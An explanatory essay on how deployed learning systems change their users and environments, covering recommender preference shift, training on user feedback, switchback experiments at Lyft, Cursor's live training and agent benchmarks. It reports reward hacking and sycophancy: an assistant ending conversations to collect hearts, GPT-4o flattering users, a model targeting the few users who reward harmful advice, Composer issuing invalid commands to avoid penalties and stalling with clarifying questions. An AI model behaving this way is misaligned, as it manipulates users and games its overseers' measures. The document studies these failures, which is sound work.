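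Searching for the optimal policy has its own risk. Perdomo and colleagues describe a forecaster whose predictions push the outcome towards whatever they predict. With a moderate push, the stable forecast differs from even odds by 0.222 and the optimal one by 0.25. The optimal forecast is more extreme because that makes outcomes more one-sided and so easier to predict. A bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk could likewise improve its accuracy by charging doubtful borrowers so much that more of them default.

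## Recommenders that change what their users want

The lender could compare policies by their earnings because money was worth the same to it throughout. A video app has no such fixed measure if the videos it shows change what people like, because its recommendations then alter the reward function.

Suppose a user gets 1 unit of value from a week of documentaries and 0.6 from a week of short clips. After four weeks of nothing but clips, she values documentaries at 0.5 and clips at 1.5. If the app shows her documentaries, her tastes stay as they were. A developer who knows all this can forecast ten weeks of either policy exactly, but the comparison depends on which tastes do the scoring:

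| Tastes used for scoring | Ten weeks of documentaries | Ten weeks of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Her first tastes | 10 | 6 |
| Her tastes in each week | 10 | 11.4 |
| Her tastes at the end of each policy | 10 | 15 |
| The tastes she has after clips, for both policies | 5 | 15 |

Documentaries score higher by her original tastes, but clips score higher by her later ones. A better forecast wouldn't resolve this conflict, because none of these figures is wrong. Making her tastes part of the state would turn the drifting environment into a larger fixed one, but the developer would still have to decide which tastes to use when scoring each week, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

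Recommenders trained for long-term engagement usually maximize the total in the second row, since they count clicks or viewing time as it happens. (The watch ratio in the Kuaishou data is a measure of this kind.)

### A long horizon rewards changing tastes

In the second row, clips fall behind documentaries by 0.4 a week for the first four weeks, then gain 0.5 a week on them. Documentaries lead by 7 to 6.9 after seven weeks, but clips lead by 8.4 to 8 after eight. A system that maximizes the next week's value shows documentaries, while one that maximizes the total over eight weeks or more shows clips, only because they will change her tastes.

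Carroll and Foote's group prove a more general version for problems with two sets of tastes and a predictable, irreversible change from one to the other. If the best long-run average after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing the user's tastes is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. The condition does not depend on whether the user would have agreed to the change.

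This risk arises only when a system is optimized on forecasts that include its own influence. The system can then raise its score by using that influence, and more accurate forecasts make it easier to find ways to do so. A weather forecasting system doesn't carry this risk because it can't affect the weather. Searching for a performatively optimal policy carries the same risk wherever a policy can change what people want.

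### Training procedures that undo short-sightedness

An obvious precaution is to train the system to optimize only for the next step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether systems trained this way continue to do so. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behavior would raise the system's score but the system learns as if it wouldn't.

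In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises its reward in the next round by 1. Always cooperating yields 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. The training algorithm gives future rewards no weight, so the agent should always defect, and with ordinary training it did.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way to tune a learning algorithm. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent. The reward stayed the same, but the learners now often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short. Learners that had cooperated in earlier rounds had higher rewards when the procedure compared learners, so it copied them.

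Cooperation appeared even when the procedure compared learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to policies changing slowly, which means a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round and is receiving the benefit. The same correlation can mislead a single learner. They tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, again with no weight on the future. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

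Krueger and colleagues' third environment simulates a news site. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click, and the site puts an article at the top of the page. Users become more interested in the topic of the top article, and each type of user becomes more or less likely to return depending on how much that article interests them. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selected among 20 learners by accuracy every ten steps, and 20 trials without it.

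Population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner. It also changed the users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Better prediction alone doesn't explain the extra drift, because above 60 percent accuracy, the learners with population-based training caused more drift than equally accurate learners without it. (Below 60 percent they caused less.)

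The simulation was bound to produce some drift because its designers specified how users react. But it also provides evidence that a training procedure can increase drift while the measure of performance stays the same. A company that tries several recommenders on live users and keeps the ones with the best figures selects in a similar way, even if each recommender predicts only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call *context swapping*. It rotates learners through copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes its users, the next learner gets the benefit. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

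### Harm without an incentive

Even a system that stays short-sighted can change its users. Suppose the app mistakes the documentary viewer for a typical clip viewer and shows her clips for a month. Her tastes shift toward clips, and the guess becomes correct. An evaluator who then checks the app's predictions against her behavior will find them accurate.

A short horizon can also hide harm. In another example from Carroll and Foote's group, clickbait gets more engagement now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would account for the later loss. The paper reports that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No horizon is therefore safe in general, because shortening it removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

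Ignoring influence altogether has the same weakness. Carroll and Foote's group compare it to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that an algorithm will treat groups fairly if it isn't given data on who belongs to which. If developers leave a viewer's tastes out of the model, the app still influences her, but they can't see that influence in the evaluation.

### Forecasting the change before release

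In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that developers forecast how a recommender would change users' tastes before releasing it. They train a neural network on logs of the items users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current tastes from her history, and an assumed formula turns these into the probability that she picks each item on a list. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the logged choices. To test a new recommender, the developer uses it to generate a list, simulates the user's choice, adds that choice to her history and repeats.

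A developer also needs a standard for judging the predicted change in users' tastes. Carroll and Dragan's group scored the items users choose against their current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the app had shown them random items. The random feed approximates life without a recommender. If a policy scores badly on both the initial and the random-feed tastes, that is a reason to investigate it. The group also trained penalized recommenders, which maximize the sum of all three scores.

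They tested this on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. All users start with tastes near the same point, but they choose more predictably in certain other regions, so a recommender can raise engagement by moving their tastes there. The table shows average totals over 1,000 users.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by first tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
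|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but judged by users' original tastes, the items it recommended had a total value of about zero. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' preferences, though less. The penalty worked best with the long horizon, because a system has to look ahead to avoid changing its users as well as to exploit them. It reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 percent, though Carroll and Dragan's group call the loss slight.

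Those scores come from the true simulated tastes, which no company can observe. When the group evaluated the same two long-horizon recommenders with the model learned from logs, the penalized one still ranked higher, but the estimated gap between their summed scores was 6.0 instead of the true 9.7. The model also estimated that the unpenalized recommender would score 2.05 by the tastes under a random feed, when its true score was −1.09. An audit with this model would have identified the worse policy but made it look much less harmful than it was.

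The group chose a simulation that gives a long-horizon system an incentive to manipulate people, so the results don't show how common the problem is. The method also depends on an assumed formula for how tastes lead to choices, although the estimates remained fairly accurate in a test where the formula was somewhat wrong.

### Whose tastes, and when

Penalizing distance from a user's initial tastes assumes that change is usually bad. But if the "clips" in the example were piano lessons, the same numbers could describe a successful education. The mathematics alone may therefore not be enough to identify the right standard. Carroll and Foote's group argue this by changing the story in a similar way, and they find that each of the eight standards they compare can fail.

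In one of their examples, an app can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first exposure at −100, but once his views have changed, he rates each later one at +100. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one.

| What the system maximizes | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Value by the user's tastes at each moment | It converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
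| Value by the tastes the user ends up with | It converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Value by the user's first tastes | It can lock in bad tastes, and it makes Derek a poet and keeps him one |
| Value by the tastes the user would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Value by current tastes, without altering how they develop | It may leave the system almost nothing it can do |
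| Value at the next step only | It chooses clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Value by one set of tastes chosen as correct | Someone has to choose, and the system may still lead the user away from those tastes |
| No loss, compared with inaction, by any tastes the user could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last standard is very restrictive, although it seems the safest. Suppose that the documentary viewer would watch half documentaries and half clips without the app, and let $c$ be the share of clips under a new policy. A week under that policy is worth $1-0.4c$ by her first tastes, so it is at least as good as a week without the app only if $c$ is 0.5 or less. It is worth $0.5+c$ by her later tastes, so it is at least as good only if $c$ is 0.5 or more. The standard therefore allows the app to show her only the mixture she would have watched without it.

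Carroll and Foote's group assume that the developer knows every possible set of tastes and how each one arises. Real developers know much less, so the choice is harder in practice. But a standard that fails for Bob or Derek may work well enough in a particular product. When all the plausible standards favor the same policy, the developer doesn't have to choose among them. The model also lets users rate the items they get but gives them no direct way to object to having their tastes changed, which matters to many people.

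### One forecast as audit and as reward

A developer can forecast a policy's influence on users without rewarding the policy for it, and use the forecast as an audit. One team trains the recommender on a different objective, another estimates what it would do to users, and the company blocks the release if the result looks bad. Training then gives the policy no direct incentive to improve its result, which is a good reason to keep forecasting despite the risks of optimizing for the forecast. The audit becomes less effective if developers keep producing new versions until one passes, because they are then selecting policies by audit score.

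In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one forecast in both ways on Meta's AI assistant. Users can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart, then used it to score ten versions of the assistant that they had not trained on this prediction. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the live change in hearts, so the forecast was an excellent way to audit heart rates.

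They then used the forecast as a reward in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared the resulting assistants on live users. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent and the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. With three times that weight, hearts rose by 28 percent and helpfulness fell by 16 percent. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and the assistant learned to end them. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and in some cases the assistant said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished.

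The forecast was right that hearts would increase, but once the assistant was optimized for hearts, they became a worse measure of whether people had got what they wanted. The experiment didn't test whether the assistant changed users' tastes.

### Assistants trained on approval

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

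The evaluations before release generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

Simulations suggest that such training can go much further. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users who took a harmful step had a good experience at first and rated the assistant more highly, so the model learned to encourage the step. In another, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else, so the problem would barely have affected an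 average over all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no increase either. Williams and colleagues call the first setting unrealistic, but the second result requires only that a few real people reward harmful advice.

Real conversations provide some support. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could lead people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Severe cases of the most common type, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. Users may have given these ratings because they were flattered, or because they really wanted someone else to decide.

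Ratings may not always push assistants towards flattery. In the *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) experiment, participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to a more flattering version. The paper adds that companies may already have tuned their models to the amount of flattery people like. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports mixed findings on whether training on human feedback causes flattery. It attributes part of the disagreement to tests that count how often a model changes its answer, which don't separate the user's influence from how firmly the model held its original answer.

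All these studies measure what people approve of, and a few also measure whether assistants change what people want. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports lasting effects on ordinary users. It also finds that people's preference for flattery doesn't weaken when they can choose a neutral or challenging assistant instead.

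Users' tastes can also shift away from what a system offers. A month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), compared assistants that seek a personal relationship with the user and assistants that avoid one. People initially found the relationship-seeking assistants more appealing, but the appeal declined with use. The study concludes that the short-term ratings typically used in training overestimate how much people will like this behavior later.

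That finding supports the remedy OpenAI proposed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the failed update. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If users tire of flattery, training on long-term satisfaction will discourage it. But if months of use make people prefer an assistant to their friends, that change will also raise long-term satisfaction, and training will reward the assistant for causing it.

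Asking people later doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They also found users who adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had validated, and then acted on them. The later judgment seems the better guide for the first group, but the second group's later judgment may be a product of the influence that the evaluator is trying to assess.

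## Comparing ride-matching policies in a live market

A company that can't forecast how a new policy will affect its users can sometimes try it on them and measure the result. Lyft, a US ride-hailing company, did this in 2021 with a system that matches drivers to riders. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) call it the first documented ride-matching system that learns in real time. Because the system keeps learning while it runs, Lyft had no final version to evaluate before release.

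### What the system learns from each ride

Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting requests and the available drivers and finds the set of matches with the highest total score. The new system bases the scores on $V(s)$, an estimate of how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns 300 dollars and another earns 150, the estimate for that place and time is 225. The score of a match is

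$$r+(1-p)\big(\gamma^{d}\,V(s')-V(s)\big),$$

where $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ the chance of a cancellation, $d$ the length of the trip, γ the discount factor and $s'$ the driver's situation at the destination.

Suppose a driver's current position is worth 60 dollars. One trip pays 20 and ends where drivers can expect another 45. A second pays 14 and ends where they can expect 58. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the first trip scores 5 and the second 12, so the system chooses the second even though its fare is lower.

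After each match, the system moves $V(s)$ a small step towards the fare plus the value of the destination. When a driver sits idle, it lowers the estimate. These updates matter because every match moves a driver. If the system sends many drivers to the second destination, they will wait longer for their next ride there. Once that destination's value has fallen from 58 to 50, the second trip scores 4, and the system chooses the first.

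Earlier systems of this kind learned driver values from past records and then kept them fixed for about a week. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes one that updates its values through periodic retraining. Lyft's live estimates for Miami rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and came back down within days. Values fixed the week before would have been too low during that whole period.

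In Lyft's tests, the share of requests for which it found no driver fell by 13 percent. Rider cancellations fell by 3 percent and five-star ratings rose by 1 percent. Lyft also estimates more than $30 million a year in additional revenue, but that figure comes from its internal models. Azagirre and colleagues give no margin of error for any of these results.

### Why Lyft couldn't split its riders

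Technology companies usually test a change by randomly assigning users to the old or the new version. This fails for matching because both groups share the same drivers. Suppose the old policy leaves 10 percent of requests without a driver and the new one would leave 6 percent. If Lyft used the new policy for half the riders, the better-placed drivers would serve everyone, and perhaps 8 percent of requests would go unserved in both groups, so the test would show no benefit. The test could also show a false benefit if the new policy took drivers from the other group to serve its own riders.

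*Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (Bright, Delarue and Lobel, 2022) proposes corrections that would let platforms keep splitting their users. Lyft instead ran a month-long *switchback experiment* in all its regions. This type of experiment alternates the whole market between two policies.

### Taking turns while demand drifts

Alternating the policies puts all riders and drivers under the same policy at any moment, but it exposes the comparison to drift because the two policies never run at the same time. Suppose policies A and B are equally good, but demand adds 1 to the result each period. Over four periods, the results are 0, 1, 2 and 3 whichever policy runs.

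| Order | Average for A | Average for B | Apparent advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| ABAB | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ABBA | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

ABBA removes the error only because the growth is steady. If the results were 0, 1, 4 and 9, B would appear to be worse by 2. Choosing the order at random cancels the error from any pattern on average, since each order is as likely as the same order with A and B swapped, but a single short experiment can still be far off.

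Lyft combined the two ideas. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues describe, Lyft divides the week into pairs of hours and randomly chooses which policy runs first in each pair. The following week, it reverses every assignment. Each pair of hours therefore follows the order ABBA, with a week between the two halves. This cancels differences between times of the week, such as Monday morning and Saturday night, and any steady growth from hour to hour. A concert in only one of the weeks still disturbs the comparison, but each region has its own random order, so such disturbances tend to average out.

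### When one policy inherits the other's drivers

Drivers don't return to their starting positions when the policy changes. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) compares a policy that always sends the nearest driver with one that keeps drivers where riders will soon need them. Right after a switch, each policy starts with drivers where the other left them, so the nearest-driver policy benefits from good placement it didn't create, and the comparison underestimates the better policy. This spillover from one period into the next is called *carry-over*. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of it to the statistician William Cochran in 1939.

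Longer periods reduce the problem. In the next table, the policies strictly alternate for two weeks. In each hour after a switch, results move halfway from their current level to the new policy's normal level.

| Length of period | Number of periods | Share of the true difference, all hours | Share without the first three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 336 | 33% | no data left |
| 4 hours | 84 | 56% | 88% |
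| 8 hours | 42 | 75% | 95% |
| 24 hours | 14 | 92% | 99% |

Longer periods leave fewer to compare, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) stresses that precision depends on the number of assignments. Fourteen daily periods give only seven for each policy, so one rainy day can distort the result. Lyft found that most of its measures took two to three hours to settle, so it needed periods of over four hours, unusually long for the company, and longer experiments to collect enough periods. It also discarded the data from just before and just after each switch.

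Hu and Wager work out how much carry-over slows the reduction in error when analysts keep all the data. With periods of length $l$ in an experiment of length $T$, carry-over affects a roughly fixed number of hours per period, so the bias is proportional to $1/l$. The experiment has $T/l$ periods, so the variance is proportional to $l/T$. The squared bias plus the variance is smallest when $l$ is proportional to $T^{1/3}$, and the typical error then shrinks only as $T^{-1/3}$. Making the experiment eight times as long therefore halves the error, whereas without carry-over it would reduce the error by a factor of 2.8.

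Discarding the first hours of each period nearly restores the faster rate, provided the policies differ by about as much in those hours as in the rest. If every switch happens just before rush hour, analysts discard the rush-hour data and may learn little about how the policies compare then. Hu and Wager solve this by choosing the policy for each period with a separate coin toss. About half the periods then continue the previous policy, so analysts can keep the early hours of those periods and count them double to replace the early hours they discard after a switch.

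All this assumes that carry-over fades quickly. If one policy's long waits drive riders away for good, those riders are also missing during the other policy's hours. The loss lowers both averages, so it barely changes the difference between them, however long the experiment runs. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carry-over, costly switching and rapid change in the system itself among the conditions that can make switchbacks unsuitable.

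### What a test in December says about July

A well-designed switchback experiment ranks two policies under the conditions in which it runs. In Hu and Wager's example, an experiment in December 2025 estimates the new policy's benefit for that month, with its particular holidays and weather. Applying the result to July requires a further assumption about how conditions will change, which must come from outside the experiment.

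Lyft tested its system in 2021, while ride-hailing was still recovering from the pandemic, and had designed it partly for a long shortage of drivers. A 13 percent reduction in unserved requests means 13 more requests served per 1,000 if 10 percent would otherwise go unserved, but fewer than 3 if only 2 percent would. The yearly revenue figure is an untested forecast extrapolated from a few weeks of results.

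Experiments can also miss slow changes in behavior. *Beyond the Experiment Window* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Airbnb and UC Berkeley, describes a search ranking that favors cheap, low-quality products. Sales may jump at first, then fall as customers lose trust and stop coming back. An experiment of a few days or weeks can end before sales fall.

### Should a deployed system ever stop learning?

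Behdin and colleagues use Lyft as one of their main examples in arguing that systems like this should never stop learning. Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, where an agent still receives a trustworthy reward signal after release but has too little capacity, time or data to find a policy that is best in every situation. Such an agent will keep meeting situations that its current policy handles badly. These situations can be identified from the reward signal, so the best agent never stops learning from it.

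The conclusion is about the best possible learner, but a company has to choose among the ones it can build. Constantly updating an estimate adds error even when nothing changes. Suppose the earnings that follow a match vary by $50 (one standard deviation) around a constant average, and a system like Lyft's moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. The estimate will typically be off by about $11, however many rides it learns from. A fixed estimate averaged over 1,000 rides is off by about $1.60, and it remains more accurate until the true value has moved by about $11. Smaller steps reduce the noise but increase the lag, as a longer averaging window does.

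Behdin and colleagues show the benefit of continued learning in a small simulation. An agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there while rust makes the joint stiffer. They saved a copy of the agent's policy every 30,000 steps of a 250,000-step run and let each copy continue without learning. With an ordinary joint, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. With a rusting joint, the copies got worse because they had never learned to push hard enough. Behdin and colleagues add that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

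This is a good argument against freezing a policy permanently, but few companies do that, and most retrain instead. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining is also a way of learning. They object mainly that people usually decide when to retrain based on what they already know. But the pendulum experiment compares the learner with frozen copies, not with a policy that engineers retrain on a sensible schedule.

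Lyft's experiment also doesn't isolate the value of learning live. The old matching system didn't use these driver values, so the gains combine the effects of two changes, looking ahead to a driver's later earnings and updating the estimates in real time. Testing a third policy that used last week's driver values would have separated the two effects. A system that keeps learning can also settle on an inferior policy because it adapts to conditions it creates, as happened with the lender's retraining.

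### Cursor's code suggestions

Behdin and colleagues' other commercial example is Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified rule of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on average

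$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so it is worth showing only when $p$ is above 25 percent. Cursor releases a version, collects users' responses, adjusts the model and releases the next version. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both models received the same requests, users accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from fewer unwanted ones. If the initial acceptance rate was 30 percent, for example, every 70 rejected suggestions would fall to about 49.

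These figures compare a new model with the previous one, though Behdin and colleagues present them as a benefit of agents that never stop learning. Cursor might have got the same result by training the model this way for a few weeks and then freezing it. As Behdin and colleagues acknowledge, the training method needs data from the current version of the model, so each update makes the existing data stale even if the users stay the same. The rapid releases therefore don't show that programmers' habits change within two hours.

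### What an approval covers

An evaluation of a system that keeps learning has to specify whether it is testing a single policy or a *learning rule*, which determines the policy the agent will use after any given history. Lyft's experiment tested a learning rule, because the driver values kept changing throughout the month. Its results are averages over all the policies that the rule produced under that month's conditions. They are evidence that the rule works in similar conditions, but not that any particular policy does, and the same rule could produce a different policy in a different market.

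Lyft limited this risk by letting only the driver values change. The procedure that turns those values into matches stays fixed. The values come from a simple weighted sum because Azagirre and colleagues considered deep learning too opaque for such a critical system. At Cursor, training changes the model itself, so approving one version gives less assurance about the next.

Cursor now also trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can be ready every five hours. Because an update may make the agent worse in unexpected ways, they test each version before release. They also describe two faults that live training introduced. At first, training discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was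 likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The team noticed the second fault when monitoring showed a drop in the rate of edits, and they changed the reward.

Tests that compare each new version only with the last can also miss a slow decline. If each version is 0.5 percent worse than the one before, and the tests can't detect a difference that small, 100 versions will reduce performance by 39 percent. At one version every five hours, that takes three weeks. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would expose the decline, and the older version could serve as the fallback that Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping ready. The older version would have to run on current users, because its old scores describe earlier conditions.

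Frequent comparisons are feasible only when results come in quickly. Cursor Tab receives 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, which is enough to measure even a small change in the acceptance rate. But if Cursor waits a month to see whether the accepted code causes trouble, it will have released hundreds of newer versions by then.

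## Software agents tested on frozen websites and tools

Few developers have enough live traffic to test a new agent the way Cursor does. Most rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. For an agent that uses a language model to operate a computer, a task might be to change a setting or fill in a form. One attempt at a task is called an episode.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta showed in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (May 2026) that a program can do well on such benchmarks without looking at the screen. They had a leading model attempt each task and recorded the clicks and keystrokes of one successful attempt. Their replay agent then repeated those actions in the same order.

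| Benchmark | Model's success rate | Replay agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks with varied starting states) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

D'Oro and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld and Claude Opus 4.6 on the other two. The MobileWorld figures cover only 96 of its 201 tasks because they couldn't run the rest reliably.

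Replay works on OSWorld and MobileWorld because both restore the same files, data and open windows before every attempt, so the same actions lead to the same result. Developers reset the environment so that no model gets an easier version of a task than another, and so that other researchers can repeat the test. On live websites, redesigns, outages and changing data make a score hard to reproduce even a few weeks later.

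### Replay and the best of k attempts

Developers often report *pass@k*, the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. D'Oro and colleagues prove that a replay agent's expected score is exactly this number. Suppose the model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt. The replay agent has a successful recording unless all $k$ attempts failed, and if the benchmark always responds in the same way, any successful recording will succeed again. Over $N$ tasks, its expected score is therefore

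$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

If a model solves every task 30 percent of the time, ten attempts at each would produce a recording of a successful run for 97 percent of tasks. The replay agent would score 97 percent, although it can't solve any task whose starting state has changed.

Pass@k makes sense for programs that write code, because a developer can generate ten versions, test them and keep one that works. It makes less sense for an agent that operates a banking app, since a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong person.

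DigiWorld varies the account data, visual theme and starting screen to prevent replay, giving over 3.2 million combinations. On DigiWorld, the replay agent succeeded only on simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends generating network delays and interface changes from a recorded random seed, so that other researchers can reproduce the variation exactly.

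A varied environment can still be stationary. DigiWorld draws from the same pool of starting states in every evaluation, so a fixed policy's expected score stays the same. Testing an agent under drift requires changing the environment so that something the agent has learned is no longer true.

### Tasks that come in versions

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, arranged tasks in chains, in which each version builds on the changes before it. The benchmark has three parts:

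- Terminal-Bench-Evo contains 89 command-line tasks, each followed by three or four altered versions. In one chain the agent always has to publish a web page on port 8080, but the folder, the permissions or the method of deployment changes.
- SWE-Chain-Evo contains 50 chains of 5 to 15 programming tasks, taken from the real history of 12 code repositories.
- PersonaMem-Evo contains 505 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change over long conversations.

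A chain counts as solved only if the agent gets every task in it right, except in SWE-Chain-Evo, where the score is the share of the chain completed before the first failure. These are the averages for eight models, with and without EvoMem, a memory system that Xu and colleagues designed:

| Part | Single tasks | Chains | Single tasks with EvoMem | Chains with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Evo | 43.6% | 21.5% | 46.0% | 27.6% |
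| SWE-Chain-Evo | 27.9% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 12.1% |
| PersonaMem-Evo | 47.3% | 40.0% | 49.0% | 43.2% |

Chain scores would be lower than single-task scores even if the environment never changed, because one mistake makes the whole chain fail. An agent that solved each of five tasks independently with probability 0.436 would complete only 1.6 percent of chains. Xu and colleagues take the low chain scores as evidence that agents struggle when an environment keeps changing, but their main results don't compare these chains with repeated runs of unchanged tasks, which is necessary to measure the effect of change.

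The chain scores rank GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the opposite order from the single-task scores. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8 percent of the terminal tasks and Gemini 53.8 percent, but Gemini completed 39.3 percent of the chains and GPT-5.5 31.8 percent. A company that needs the same job to keep working through several upgrades might therefore prefer Gemini.

### A rule that changes without notice

In Terminal-Bench-Evo, the agent gets new instructions with each version. But *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules without telling the agent. In each of 256 episodes, the agent makes a series of decisions, such as how strongly to intervene in a factory's production schedule. Each decision comes with eight numbers, and a hidden rule based on three of them determines which of four actions is best.

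The cases arrive in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, the agent may make up as many as 16 cases of its own, which Wang and colleagues call *probes*, and see how well each action would do in them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, a different number replaces one of the three that matter, and the effect of one of the other two reverses. The agent can detect these changes only from lower rewards or new probes.

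Random choices score 0 and the best possible choices score 100. Wang and colleagues also ran seven of their eight models with a fixed rule to measure the effect of the change.

| Model | Score, rule changes | Score, rule fixed | Difference in points | Probes, rule changes | Probes, rule fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 0.6 | 99 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 14.7 | 113 | 85 |
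| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 12.9 | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 6.0 | 23 | 21 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 0.1 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |

The eighth model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, had the highest score under the changing rule, 67.3.

The paper gives the average gain from removing the change as 6.2 percent, but this figure is in percentage points and leaves out Qwen3.5-9B. The average for all seven models is 5.3 points. DeepSeek's gain of 14.7 points is a 28 percent increase over its score under the changing rule.

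The two weakest models gained almost nothing because they had barely learned the first rule and so had little performance to lose when it changed. Wang and colleagues say GPT-6-Sol's gain was small because it adapted well enough to score close to its drift-free ceiling. To reach that score, it used 42 more probes than under the fixed rule.

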